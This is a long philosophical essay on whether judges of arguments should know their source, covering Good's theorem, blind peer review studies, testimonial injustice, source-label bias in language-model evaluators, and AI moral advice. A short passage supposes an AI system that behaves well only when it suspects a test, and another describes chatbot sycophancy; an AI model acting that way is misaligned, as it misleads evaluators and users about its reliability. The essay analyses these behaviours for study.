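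Other philosophers who reject independent moral facts still allow for moral truth and knowledge. Hills points out that they then face the same question as everyone else about why people shouldn't gain moral knowledge from testimony. Sliwa quotes one of them, Allan Gibbard, who held that when someone else independently finds a norm credible under the right conditions, that is a reason to accept it. On Gibbard's view, it would still matter to a reader whether the essay's author had reached the principle independently or merely repeated it for a client.

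## Why a judge might choose not to know the source

Many journals hide authors' names from referees, and many universities identify exam scripts by number instead of name. This practice, called blinding, withholds the source from a judge so that the judge assesses only the content. If a speaker's identity can be evidence about an argument, blinding discards evidence, so anyone who recommends it should explain why.

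### Free information and Good's theorem

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence tells people to use all their available evidence when working out a probability. It is hard to say why this principle is right, even though it seems obvious. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes an example that the logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931. Someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then we notice a mark on its back, and we know that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both 3/13 and 1/5 are correct relative to the evidence behind them, so we need some further reason to bet on the basis of 1/5.

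The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a theorem about decisions. Hosiasson had given a related argument, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that appeared long after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Suppose a person must choose one of several acts, Aⱼ, whose value depends on which of several hypotheses, Hᵢ, is true. The utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true is uᵢⱼ. Before choosing, the person can make a free observation with possible results Eₖ. Good proved that:

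Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act without looking. The idea of the proof is that a person who looks can still do whatever they would have done without looking, so looking can't make them worse off on average. If some result makes a different act better, they can switch to it and gain. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the result.

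The theorem assumes that the person maximises expected utility and will update on the result by Bayes' theorem. Looking must also have no downside of its own and must not change the facts that determine how well each act turns out. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" without such conditions. For instance, looking has a downside for a referee who would come under pressure from a powerful author after learning the name.

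Good's theorem is about gathering evidence, whereas Carnap's principle is about using evidence one already has. According to Torsell, Good connected the two by treating what a person already knows as a record, so that consulting the record counts as another observation. On this view, a judge who sees the author's name and disregards it makes the same mistake as one who refuses to look. In practice, however, a judge who has seen the name may be unable to disregard it, so the name has to be hidden before the judge starts reading.

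### A judge who trusts the source too much

Good's theorem doesn't apply to a judge who will update badly. Suppose a judge has to accept or reject essays, and accepting an unsound essay does as much harm as accepting a sound one does good. The judge should then accept an essay only if their credence that it is sound is above 0.50. Based on content alone, the judge's credence for one essay is 0.40. The author is a specialist, and given the text, this fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of soundness. The credence should rise to 0.44, so the judge should still reject the essay. But this judge is too impressed by specialists and treats the ratio as 4, which raises the credence to 0.73, and wrongly accepts the essay. A judge who didn't know the author would have stayed at 0.40 and correctly rejected it.

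In a hypothetical set of 100 essays that all read like this one, 40 are sound and 60 are unsound. Specialists wrote 24 of the sound essays (60%) and 30 of the unsound ones (50%), which gives the ratio of 1.2. The overconfident judge accepts all 54 of the specialists' essays, and so accepts more unsound essays than sound ones. A judge who updates correctly rejects all 100 essays, and so does a blind judge.

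Now suppose the ratio really is 4, because specialists wrote 32 of the 40 sound essays and 12 of the 60 unsound ones. Accepting the specialists' 44 essays yields 20 more good acceptances than bad ones, and a blind judge forgoes that gain. With these invented figures, blinding raises the judge's net good acceptances by 6 in the first case and lowers them by 20 in the second. Blinding therefore helps the overconfident judge only if the first case is more than three times as common as the second.

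Overweighting the source also does no harm unless it changes the decision. A judge who uses 4 instead of 1.2 goes wrong only on essays whose content alone gives a credence between 0.20 and about 0.45. The judge would accept better essays without the specialist's name and reject worse ones even with it. Blinding therefore helps most with borderline work, which is also where accurate information about the source would be most useful.

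### A Nobel laureate's name on a manuscript

Experiments can test whether real judges overweight sources. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did so in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it, and 534 sent in reports. The cleanest comparison is among 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author and who then received a manuscript naming only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody.

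| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Names also affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who answered an invitation, 39% accepted if it named Smith and 29% if it named Inoua. Those who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's judged it less harshly than reviewers whose invitations were anonymous. When the invitation named the author, as it would in ordinary reviewing with visible authors, Inoua's disadvantage compared with full anonymity was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

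These differences don't by themselves show that the reviewers were irrational. They all read the same paper, but they couldn't repeat all the work behind it, and a laureate's record is some evidence about the parts they took on trust. A Bayesian reviewer who wasn't given a name would average over the possible authors and end up between the other two groups, as the anonymous group did. We also can't infer from the percentages how much weight each reviewer gave the name. If many reviewers were close to rejecting the paper, giving the name a little weight could have changed the decisions of a quarter of them. To show that they gave it too much weight, someone would have to find out how often papers that read like this one hold up when laureates write them and when novices do.

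The reviewers' answers to more specific questions are harder to defend. Smith's name raised the ratings on all six questions, including those about whether the organisation and the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers could see these for themselves and judge them without trusting anyone, so the name should have made almost no difference. Huber and colleagues compare the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others. They recommend hiding authors' names from reviewers as a minimum, and the ratings of the figures and tables support this better than the headline percentages do.

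In an older and more famous study, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted twelve published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, after replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented ones of low status. Nine of the articles went through review undetected, and the journals rejected eight of those (*Publishing Without Journals*, 2026). But review decisions vary even when the affiliation stays the same. Experiments at the NeurIPS conference found that about half of accepted papers would have been rejected if the review process had been run again. If a selective journal rejects 80% of good papers on a second try, it has a 44% chance of rejecting at least eight out of nine, whatever the affiliation. Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their original affiliations, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the change.

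### Labels and language models

Language models now evaluate a great deal of text, and researchers can show them the same text under different source labels. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, making 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from France, China or the USA, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

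Average agreement was above 90% when no source was given. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose ratings fell by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Attributing a statement to a language model made much less difference. Three of the models agreed slightly less with statements by a language model than with statements by a person, and the fourth did not.

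DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement calling for the recognition of Taiwan as an independent state at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". If we read these scores as credences, no plausible likelihood ratio could justify the change. Even a fall from 85% to 5% would require Chinese speakers to be about a hundred times more likely to make this statement if it was wrong than if it was right. The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 scored a defence of universal healthcare at 95% for "a person" and 0% for "a person from the USA", because the defence didn't fit the American system. Both models seem to have rated how well the view matched the speaker, not whether it was right.

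These changes are so extreme that they are easy to recognise as mistakes. For smaller changes, an idw press release about the study advises users to ask a model the same question with and without the source, and says that a different answer probably means bias. This is good advice if the user wants the model to assess only reasoning that is fully in the text. But if the text contains claims that the model has to take on trust, a good evaluator's answer should sometimes change with the source.

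Questions with known answers provide a clearer standard. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), researchers added a note supporting a wrong answer to questions that a model almost always got right on its own. The model's error rate was roughly 10 to 25 percentage points higher when the note came from an authority instead of another participant. But the notes were always misleading, so the experiment doesn't measure what the model would gain from authorities who are usually right.

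A label can also change a judge's rating of an answer without changing whether the judge corrects its errors. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated answers about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the answers were labeled as their own. But in the comparison where the earlier answers were wrong, the models corrected all of them under either label.

### Injustice to the author

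Judges may also owe blinding to authors, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the idea of testimonial injustice. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) quotes her description of it as "a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer". It harms the speaker as someone who knows things. People don't learn what she could have told them, and if it happens often enough, she may start to doubt what she knows.

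Testimonial injustice requires more than a wrong estimate of reliability. Bondy (2010), in *Argumentative Injustice*, explains that Fricker allows hearers to use stereotypes, such as that doctors are trustworthy about health, because nobody could get through a day without them. A false stereotype may be an innocent mistake, but it becomes a prejudice when the hearer is to blame for keeping it, for example despite contrary evidence.

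Bondy extends the idea to arguments. Argumentative injustice occurs when a prejudice about the arguer leads an audience to give too much or too little credence to the premises, or to how well they support the conclusion. Suppose a student thinks a brilliant professor has drawn a conclusion that doesn't follow, but is tempted to take the professor's word that it does. If the temptation comes from a culpable stereotype, this is also an injustice, even though it favors the professor.

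Fricker doesn't count excess credibility as an injustice, because it usually benefits the person who gets it and needn't leave less for others. Bondy replies that arguers want the better reasons to decide the matter, and undeserved credit prevents this just as undeserved doubt does. People may also stop challenging an arguer they hold in too high regard. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* goes further and holds that credibility can be a finite good. This is true at a journal with a fixed number of pages, where a weak paper accepted because of Smith's name takes the place of someone else's.

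Bondy's remedy is "metadistrust", or distrust of our own inclinations to trust or distrust members of stereotyped groups. This is sensible but hard to apply, since it doesn't tell us how far to correct. The judge who treats a ratio of 1.2 as 4 may know about the bias but not whether to divide by two or by five. Blinding spares the judge from guessing, and Bondy cites anonymous refereeing as a practice with this purpose.

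### Editors who know some of their authors

An accurate judge can still put some authors at a disadvantage. Heesen (2017) shows this with a model of a journal in *When journal editors play favorites*. Each author has an average quality, and each paper's quality varies around its author's average. The editor can't observe quality directly but gets an unbiased, imperfect report from a reviewer. The editor knows the personal averages of some authors, but only the community's average for the rest. The editor combines the report with this knowledge using Bayes' theorem and publishes every paper whose estimated quality is above a fixed bar.

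Suppose the community's papers average 50 in quality, and an editor accepts a paper if its estimated quality is at least 64. Authors' averages vary around 50, each author's papers vary around that author's average, and reviewers' reports vary around a paper's true quality, all with a standard deviation of 10. Three papers each get a report of 70. The editor knows that the first author averages 60 and the second averages 40, so the estimates for their papers are 65 and 55. The editor doesn't know the third author and starts from 50, but with more uncertainty, so the report gets more weight. The estimate for that paper is 63.3, and the editor accepts only the first paper.

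Heesen proves that if the bar is above the community's average, the editor will accept a larger share of papers from known authors than from unknown ones, even if the two groups are equally good. Knowing an author's record raises some estimates and lowers others, so more of them clear a high bar. With the figures above, the editor accepts about 12.7% of papers from known authors and 11.3% from unknown ones. Heesen also proves that the accepted papers by known authors are better on average, and in this example they average 70.1, compared with 69.6 for unknown authors. Readers therefore benefit from what Heesen calls connection bias, though only slightly in this case.

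The evidence on whether this happens at real journals is mixed. Heesen cites several studies in which papers by authors with ties to the editor got more citations. *Social Ties in Academia* (2015) reached a similar conclusion about leading economics journals. But *Why Are Connections to Editorial Board Members of Economics Journals Valuable?* (Ductor 2022) used more data and found no such gain in quality and, if anything, some favouritism.

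Heesen argues that connection bias wrongs the authors it disadvantages, even when it helps readers, and calls it an epistemic injustice in Fricker's sense. This seems to stretch the term, because an editor in the model holds no prejudice and makes no mistake. Still, the third author can reasonably call the decision unfair, since the paper got the same report as the first one and the editor turned it down because of whom the editor knew.

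Identity bias, where an editor marks authors down for something like their gender, is different because it harms readers as well as authors. Hiding names from the editor removes both biases, and whether readers gain overall depends on how strong each is. Heesen thinks the benefit of knowing authors disappears in mathematics and parts of the humanities. In the model, this would happen if the reviewer's report measured quality without error. The editor's estimate would then equal the report whoever wrote the paper, so hiding the name would not harm readers.

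An editor who gets each decision right may still harm a field over time, since new authors have no record and need acceptances to build one. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences, covering 21,535 papers. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the papers where reviewers could see authors' names, after allowing for each conference's size, age and reputation. This wasn't an experiment, so the conferences may have differed in other ways. Heesen and Romeijn, in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, raise a similar worry about editors who favour prominent research programmes, because a science with only one approach progresses more slowly. Good's theorem accounts for these harms only if the editor's utilities include them.

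### Two constitutions for AI evaluators

Developers of AI evaluators have to decide whether their systems should consider an argument's source. Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that they should settle this with explicit rules for how a system forms and expresses judgments, and compares two approaches. The "Platonic" approach has the system rate an argument only on its logic and evidence by default. The "Liberal" approach, which is unrelated to liberal politics, lets the system consider the source if it does so openly and applies the same reasoning to every side.

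Loi's evidence that current systems lack such rules includes a preregistered study with 2,976 ratings. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. With the same attributions, a civil-rights argument received 0.74 and 0.72. A fixed preference for one group would have produced the same gap on both texts, so the effect must depend on the combination of source and argument.

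Claude Sonnet 4 treated unexpected views inconsistently in an earlier, exploratory audit. It lowered its rating of a case for keeping Germany's limit on public borrowing when the label named a politician whose party usually favours public investment, because the view seemed out of character. But it raised its rating of a case for loosening the limit when the label named a fiscal conservative, because such a person must have had strong reasons to change their mind. Either inference can be reasonable, since an unexpected view may suggest that the label is false or that the speaker is sincere. The model gave no criterion for when each applies, and the order of the labels may also have affected the ratings.

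The Platonic approach has the advantage of a clear standard that outsiders can test by swapping source labels. Loi accepts that it is right where the system can inspect everything, as with a proof, but argues that AI systems mostly deal with testimony, and that ignoring the source then discards evidence. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, the admission carries extra weight because it goes against the executive's interests. A Platonic designer could try to write rules for such cases in advance, but Loi doubts that any list could cover which statements go against which speakers' interests. Under the Liberal approach, the system would reason about those interests case by case, using speakers' documented positions rather than stereotypes.

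Loi is right about what an ideal evaluator would do, and Good's theorem supports this. But the Liberal approach relies on the system's judgment about sources, which the experiments show is often poor. A system that gives Taiwanese independence 0% because the speaker is Chinese would be more accurate if it never saw the label. Until a system can weigh sources well, it may do better with the Platonic rule, even though that rule wastes evidence.

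The disagreement narrows when Loi turns to mixed cases. Loi wants the system to judge the parts it can inspect, such as the logic, without regard to the source, and to consider the source only for premises that rest on trust. The system should also assess separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. Doubting that CODEPINK wrote a national-security argument calls the attribution into question but doesn't weaken the argument.

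### Judging blind and then updating

A judge can get much of the benefit of blinding and still use the source as evidence. The judge reads the essay without the name, writes down a credence, then learns the name and updates once, using the likelihood ratio of the name given the text. The name can't affect the reading because the judge learns it afterwards. Heesen's editor does something similar when the reviewer gets an anonymous manuscript and the editor later adds their own knowledge of the author. The procedure also shows how much weight the judge gave the name. A judge who wrote down 0.40 and then 0.73 used a likelihood ratio of about 4, and a colleague can ask why.

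For the second step, the judge needs the ratio among essays that read like the one in question, which can be much lower than the ratio among essays in general. Suppose the judge has accurate records of 400 essays. Specialists wrote 80 of the 100 sound ones and 60 of the 300 unsound ones, so the ratio for a specialist is 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4. Among the 100 of these essays that read like the one in question, the ratio is only 1.2. Specialists tend to write better essays, and the judge has already given this essay credit for its quality, so using 4 would count the same advantage twice.

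A judge who guesses the author while reading can also double count. If the prose or the references made the judge almost certain that a specialist wrote the essay, the blind credence already reflects this, and the name should barely change it. Judges could write down their guess along with their credence, so that they update only on what the name adds.

Updating the premises and the whole argument separately leads to the same mistake. In the shrimp example, the marine biologist's word on the first premise raised the reader's credence that the argument is sound from 0.36 to 0.62. If the reader then raises it again because biologists tend to argue well about shrimp, they are probably counting the biologist's expertise twice. It is safer to go through the premises one at a time and adjust the credence only in those that rest on the author's word.

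Nothing in the procedure prevents a prejudiced judge from using a prejudiced ratio at the second step. A journal could keep the blind scores and check years later whether, among papers with similar scores, those by well-known authors held up more often. If they did, the editor could base the ratio on that evidence. Otherwise, the journal could drop the second step. This check works for claims that later research can test, but not for moral principles, so a judge of moral arguments who suspects their own prejudices has more reason to stop after the first step.

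## When ignoring AI authorship is irrational and when it is fair

A judge who reads an essay blind and then learns who wrote it has to work out what the author's identity adds to their assessment, which is harder when the author is an AI system. A reader who trusts a marine biologist about shrimp relies on someone who has studied them, believes what she writes and would be embarrassed to get it wrong. An AI system that writes the same words has never watched a shrimp, and philosophers disagree about whether it believes anything, but it may still be right about shrimp more often than the biologist.

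### Whether AI text is testimony

TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that people read to engage with the thinking behind the words. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) Someone who asserts something stakes their reputation on it, can answer questions about it and may revise it later. TsviBT thinks nobody does these things for AI text, so people shouldn't share it as if a person had written it. On this view, two identical texts can deserve different reactions, just as the same report of three heads meant different things depending on how the speaker had chosen the coin flips.

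One commenter tests this with two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' stories about human rights abuses. If both posts turn out to be AI output, the number is as valuable as before because readers can check it, but the stories are worthless. So TsviBT's conclusion holds for what readers must take on trust but not for what they can check, and most moral essays contain some of each.

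Another commenter pointed out that GPT-5 had written code and corrected its own work while solving a scientific problem, which looks like an investigation. TsviBT replied that this wasn't the kind of investigation that leads to new concepts. That is a much narrower claim than saying nobody is investigating anything. TsviBT also argued that even if AI systems have minds, a person who posts AI text is not giving his or her own testimony. A third commenter observed that nearly the same is true of someone who hires a ghostwriter.

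Many philosophers deny that AI systems can testify. *Can Conversational AIs Testify?* (Faria, 2024) summarises the orthodox view that these systems are at most instruments from which people can gain knowledge, like thermometers. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) traces this view to three assumptions about testifiers: they intend to testify, they are responsible for what they say, and others can trust them and not merely rely on them. Even Jennifer Lackey limits testimony to persons, though her definition includes communications that only the hearer takes as conveying information.

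Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that an AI system generates and delivers without direct human involvement, that states or implies a proposition, and that comes across much as a person's testimony would. The people and institutions behind the system are responsible for the output's truth, though Freiman leaves open how they share that responsibility.

In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that a new category doesn't tell us how much to believe AI text, and may leave out cases that matter. Bell imagines a student who has several language models write about the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in one of the texts. The professor can tell that an AI wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The text may not count as AI-testimony, because the student selected it. Bell suggests that we treat an AI system as if it were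 a human testifier, except where a difference between the two affects the question.

Bell's approach is more useful for judging arguments, because the Bayesian model of sources uses only how often a source affirms true claims and how often it affirms false ones. Evidence doesn't have to be testimony. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman discusses, calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but thinks a listener who discovers that a machine is speaking can still have good reason to believe it. If an AI system affirms 80% of true claims about crustaceans and 20% of false ones, its affirmation of such a claim has a likelihood ratio of 4, whether or not we call it testimony.

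AI text can also help a reader without being evidence. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, describe two scientists who always joke that the other's new paper gets the statistics wrong. One of them hears the joke, thinks back to her draft and realises that she did make a mistake. The joke was not evidence of the mistake, since her colleague would have told it anyway, but it prompted her to check. An AI system can likewise draw a reader's attention to a moral consideration that the reader then judges without relying on the system.

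### Whether an AI's answer should replace the reader's own reasons

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares two views of how people should use the output of an AI system more reliable than they are. Under AI preemptionism, the system's answer should replace the user's own reasons. Lange defends the total evidence view, under which the answer is one reason for the user to weigh with the others.

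Preemptionists appeal to track records. Suppose a system gets 95% of the yes-or-no questions in some field right and a user gets 70% right, and they make their mistakes independently. A user who always adopts the system's answer will be right 95% of the time, and one who sometimes overrules it will do worse, unless they can tell when it is wrong. But the user's own answer is still informative. The two will agree on 68 of every 100 questions, and the system will be right on about 98% of those. On the 32 where they disagree, it will be right only 89% of the time. The user should accept the system's answer either way, but a preemptionist would be 95% confident in both cases, which matters when a mistake would do serious harm.

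The two views coincide if the system has already taken account of everything the user knows and has weighed it at least as well. The user's reasons then add no further evidence once its answer is known. Lange worries that users will assume the system has done this because it is usually right, even though it never had their information.

Lange therefore recommends that users defer to a proven system by default but hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the field where the system has been proven, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't take into account. Nobody has validated an AI system on moral questions the way hospitals can validate one that reads scans, so on Lange's view readers should rarely just defer to AI about ethics. Lange adds that experts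 who always defer may lose the skills they need to notice when a system is wrong, a loss that isn't reflected in the system's accuracy on any single question.

### What AI authorship reveals

"An AI system wrote this" is a vague description of an author. In the persuasion study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the same model was much less accurate when the researchers told it to persuade with facts and evidence. A reader may therefore learn more from the model's instructions than from knowing that an AI wrote the text. It also matters whether the system could look things up and whether a person checked the result.

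Correct terminology and a confident grasp of detail also suggest that a human author has studied the subject, because they are hard to fake. AI systems write fluently about almost everything, so their fluency is much weaker evidence that they are right. TsviBT complained in 2025 that people usually admit when they don't know a specialised subject, while language models, at least on reproductive biology, often gave vague or false summaries. Newer models are better, but a reader still can't tell from the tone which claims are weak.

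The best-known evidence on AI's moral competence is about how good its advice seems. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that Dillion and colleagues (2025) found people rated AI moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a moral expert's. This is some evidence of competence if the raters are decent moral judges. But we would expect the same ratings for a system that is good at telling people what they find reasonable, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. McGrath's calibration problem applies to AI as it does to people.

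In one respect, AI systems are easier to test than people. An experimenter can put the same dilemma to a system in a hundred wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and see whether its verdict changes with irrelevant details. Questions with settled answers are less useful as tests, because a developer can train a system on the accepted answers without making it better at new questions.

Tests are also a poor guide if a system behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose a dependable system handles 95% of moral test questions well. A flawed one also handles 95% well when it suspects a test, but only 60% otherwise. If the flawed system never suspected a test, the dependable one would be nearly 10,000 times as likely to give twenty good answers out of twenty. If the flawed system suspected a test 80% of the time, the dependable one would be less than 5 times as likely to do so. A dependable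 system may also suspect tests, so suspicion isn't evidence of bad judgment, but it does make a good test record weaker evidence of good judgment.

Developers also train their systems to express particular moral views. If a developer trained a system to say that animal suffering matters, the system would say so whether or not it was true, so its agreement with the shrimp essay's principle would add nothing to the developer's reasons. Those reasons may be good, especially if the developer consulted people who had thought hard about the question. But a reader who counts the developer, the system and those people as separate supporters is counting the same opinion several times.

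The remaining question is who gains if the reader is convinced. Lange says preemptionism is appealing partly because AI systems work without the social and economic pressures that give human experts conflicts of interest. But the developers who decide how to train these systems do face those pressures. An AI system's essay against regulating AI companies deserves much the same suspicion as an essay by one of the companies. On other topics, the developer may care only that users come back, which can lead to what Bell and others call sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a chatbot agrees with users 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Its disagreement has a ratio of 4 in favour of their being wrong, so users should give its disagreement more weight.

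### Copies are not independent witnesses

Three independent reports that shrimp can suffer, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, multiply the odds by 27 and raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.96. Three copies of one report multiply the odds by 3 and raise the same credence to only 0.75, because the other two copies would match the first whether or not shrimp can suffer.

Asking one AI system the same question in three conversations is much like getting three copies of one answer. The answers may vary a little, so repetition can expose a random slip, but not something the system learned wrongly. Systems from different companies are more independent, though they have learned from much of the same text. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that three systems share whatever produced their answers, and otherwise treats them as independent, their agreement should raise the reader's credence only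 to about 0.82. Even moderate doubt about independence therefore removes most of the benefit of asking more than one system.

Testimony from several people can also depend on a single source. In TsviBT's example, David thinks his community should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both are relying on Eve. David can find this out by asking Carol and Bob how they know. AI makes such dependence harder to trace, because one system's output can appear under different people's names and in different words. If ten people each have the same system write an essay about shrimp farming, it will look to readers as if ten authors reached the same view. The essays may be good evidence of what those ten people are willing to sign, but they are hardly better evidence about shrimp farming than one essay. Even if the system is excellent, readers need to know that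 it wrote the essays so that they don't count them as ten independent sources.

### How people respond to AI moral advice

Landes and colleagues ran three experiments testing whether people in the UK weigh the source of moral advice, its reasons, or neither. In the first, 189 people judged six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after learning it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label had no significant effect on their answers.

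In the second experiment, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated this version at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the good version at 38. Both versions then gave the same advice on a dilemma, and the researchers found no significant difference in how much it changed people's answers.

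A Bayesian reader would trust the useless version less, unless the advice contained reasons the reader could judge independently. The third experiment tested whether such reasons explained the result. All 663 participants used the good version, which then recommended the selfish option. One group saw good reasons for it, a second saw only a restatement of the dilemma, and a third saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. Answers moved about 8 points towards the selfish option in the first two groups, which did not differ significantly, and about 7 points away from it in the third.

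Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation itself unless something about it is obviously wrong. This is plausible, but the good reasons, such as the advantages of an extra $100, may have had little effect because people had already thought of them. In the laptop dilemma, the restatement also ended with the higher offer, which could have been a nudge. The reaction to absurd reasons was unexpected and needs to be replicated. If it is real, people seem to have mistakenly treated a bad argument for an option as evidence against it, since a silly case for selling the laptop online is not a reason to sell it to the uncle.

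*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study of 165 people in Russia, found that people conformed more to a supposed AI system when it gave reasons. Apart from a control group, participants answered 18 dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In 12 of them, they first heard answers that went against common moral opinion. These came from six actors on a video call, from an AI that gave only answers, or from an AI that added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. Both AIs were recordings in a robotic voice. On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons was not significant.

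Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons. People seem to have gone along with the actors to avoid standing out, but to have accepted the AI's answers. The two studies may have reached different results about reasons because Landes and colleagues padded the unexplained advice to the same length as the rest, while the answers without reasons in the Russian study were short. A philosophical principle may also help more in a strange dilemma about killing than in a familiar one about a laptop.

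Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had ChatGPT argue against the judgments 130 people had just made about two trolley dilemmas. Afterward, 32% reversed their judgment on one dilemma and 37% on the other. General trust in AI didn't predict who would change their mind, but low confidence in the first answer did. The study had no group that answered twice without a counterargument, so some of these people might have switched anyway. Because ChatGPT always opposed the person's first answer, the side it took was no evidence about the dilemma, and the same was true of the chatbot in the Hong Kong study.

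None of these studies shows that people reached worse moral conclusions, because the dilemmas have no agreed answers. But participants often changed their answers without giving much weight to how reliable the source was. Accepting AI arguments too readily is therefore also a danger, and in everyday use it may be a greater one than dismissing them unfairly.

### A short argument from premises the reader already holds

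Ignoring authorship is irrational if a reader could expect to judge more accurately by using it, and fair if it wrongs nobody. Suppose an AI system gives the owner of the laptop an argument that breaking a promise just to make a little more money is wrong, that selling the laptop online would do exactly that, and that selling it online would therefore be wrong. The owner already held both premises with a credence of 0.95 but had never put them together. If the premises are independent, the owner's credence that the argument is sound should be 0.90, and learning that an AI wrote it should not change this. Ignoring the authorship is both fair and rational here because the owner does not have to trust the system to assess the argument.

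If an argument is valid, a fact that the author left out can make it unsound only by making a premise false. An owner who suspects that the system chose those two premises because they are easy to accept without thinking can therefore check them again for exceptions. Perhaps the uncle wouldn't mind, or the owner needs the $100 for rent. The owner knows more about both than the system does, and the check takes a minute. If the owner finds an exception, that exception is the reason to reject the argument. Otherwise, the credence should stay at 0.90.

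### The shrimp essay with unchecked biology

The reader of the shrimp essay does have to take something on the author's word. Suppose, as before, that the reader starts with a credence of 0.5 that farmed shrimp can suffer, and thinks the author is equally likely to be the marine biologist or the anonymous poster. The author's word then raises this credence to 0.72, and the reader's credence that the argument is sound is 0.52. If the reader then learns that an AI system wrote the essay, and thinks the system is 70% likely to be reliable about crustaceans, the two credences rise to 0.78 and 0.56. If the reader lowers the 70% to 30% because a campaign group told the system to make the strongest possible case, the credences fall to 0.62 and 0.45.

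So it is irrational to ignore the authorship here, but learning that an AI wrote the argument can raise or lower the reader's credence, depending on who the reader had expected the author to be. Only credence in the biology should change, because the reader has already checked the logic and is confident enough of the moral principle that the system's support would add little.

The strongest reason to ignore the authorship anyway is that readers seldom know which system wrote a text, what someone asked it to do, or whether anyone checked the result, so the 70% is a guess about a large and varied group of authors. Such a reader should use an average over the ways people produce essays like this one. If that average is close to what the reader would expect of an unknown human author, the credence will barely change, and ignoring the authorship will do little harm. But the reader can also improve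 the estimate by checking whether the essay correctly describes a few of the studies it cites.

### A long argument for a startling and costly conclusion

Suppose an AI system produces a 60-page argument that people should give most of their savings to reduce the suffering of wild insects. The argument has 30 steps, and a careful reader is 98% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the reader's credence that the argument is sound should be about 0.55. But before reading it, the reader gave the conclusion a credence of only 0.02.

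The reader can't keep both figures, because a sound argument has a true conclusion. The low starting credence is a reason to suspect that at least one step is false, even if every step looks convincing. A small overestimate at each step is enough to explain the conflict. If the reader should have been only 90% sure of each step, the figure for the whole argument drops from 0.55 to 0.04. A skilled author can make a reader 98% sure of a step that deserves only 90%, and the reader is unlikely to notice this at every one of the thirty steps.

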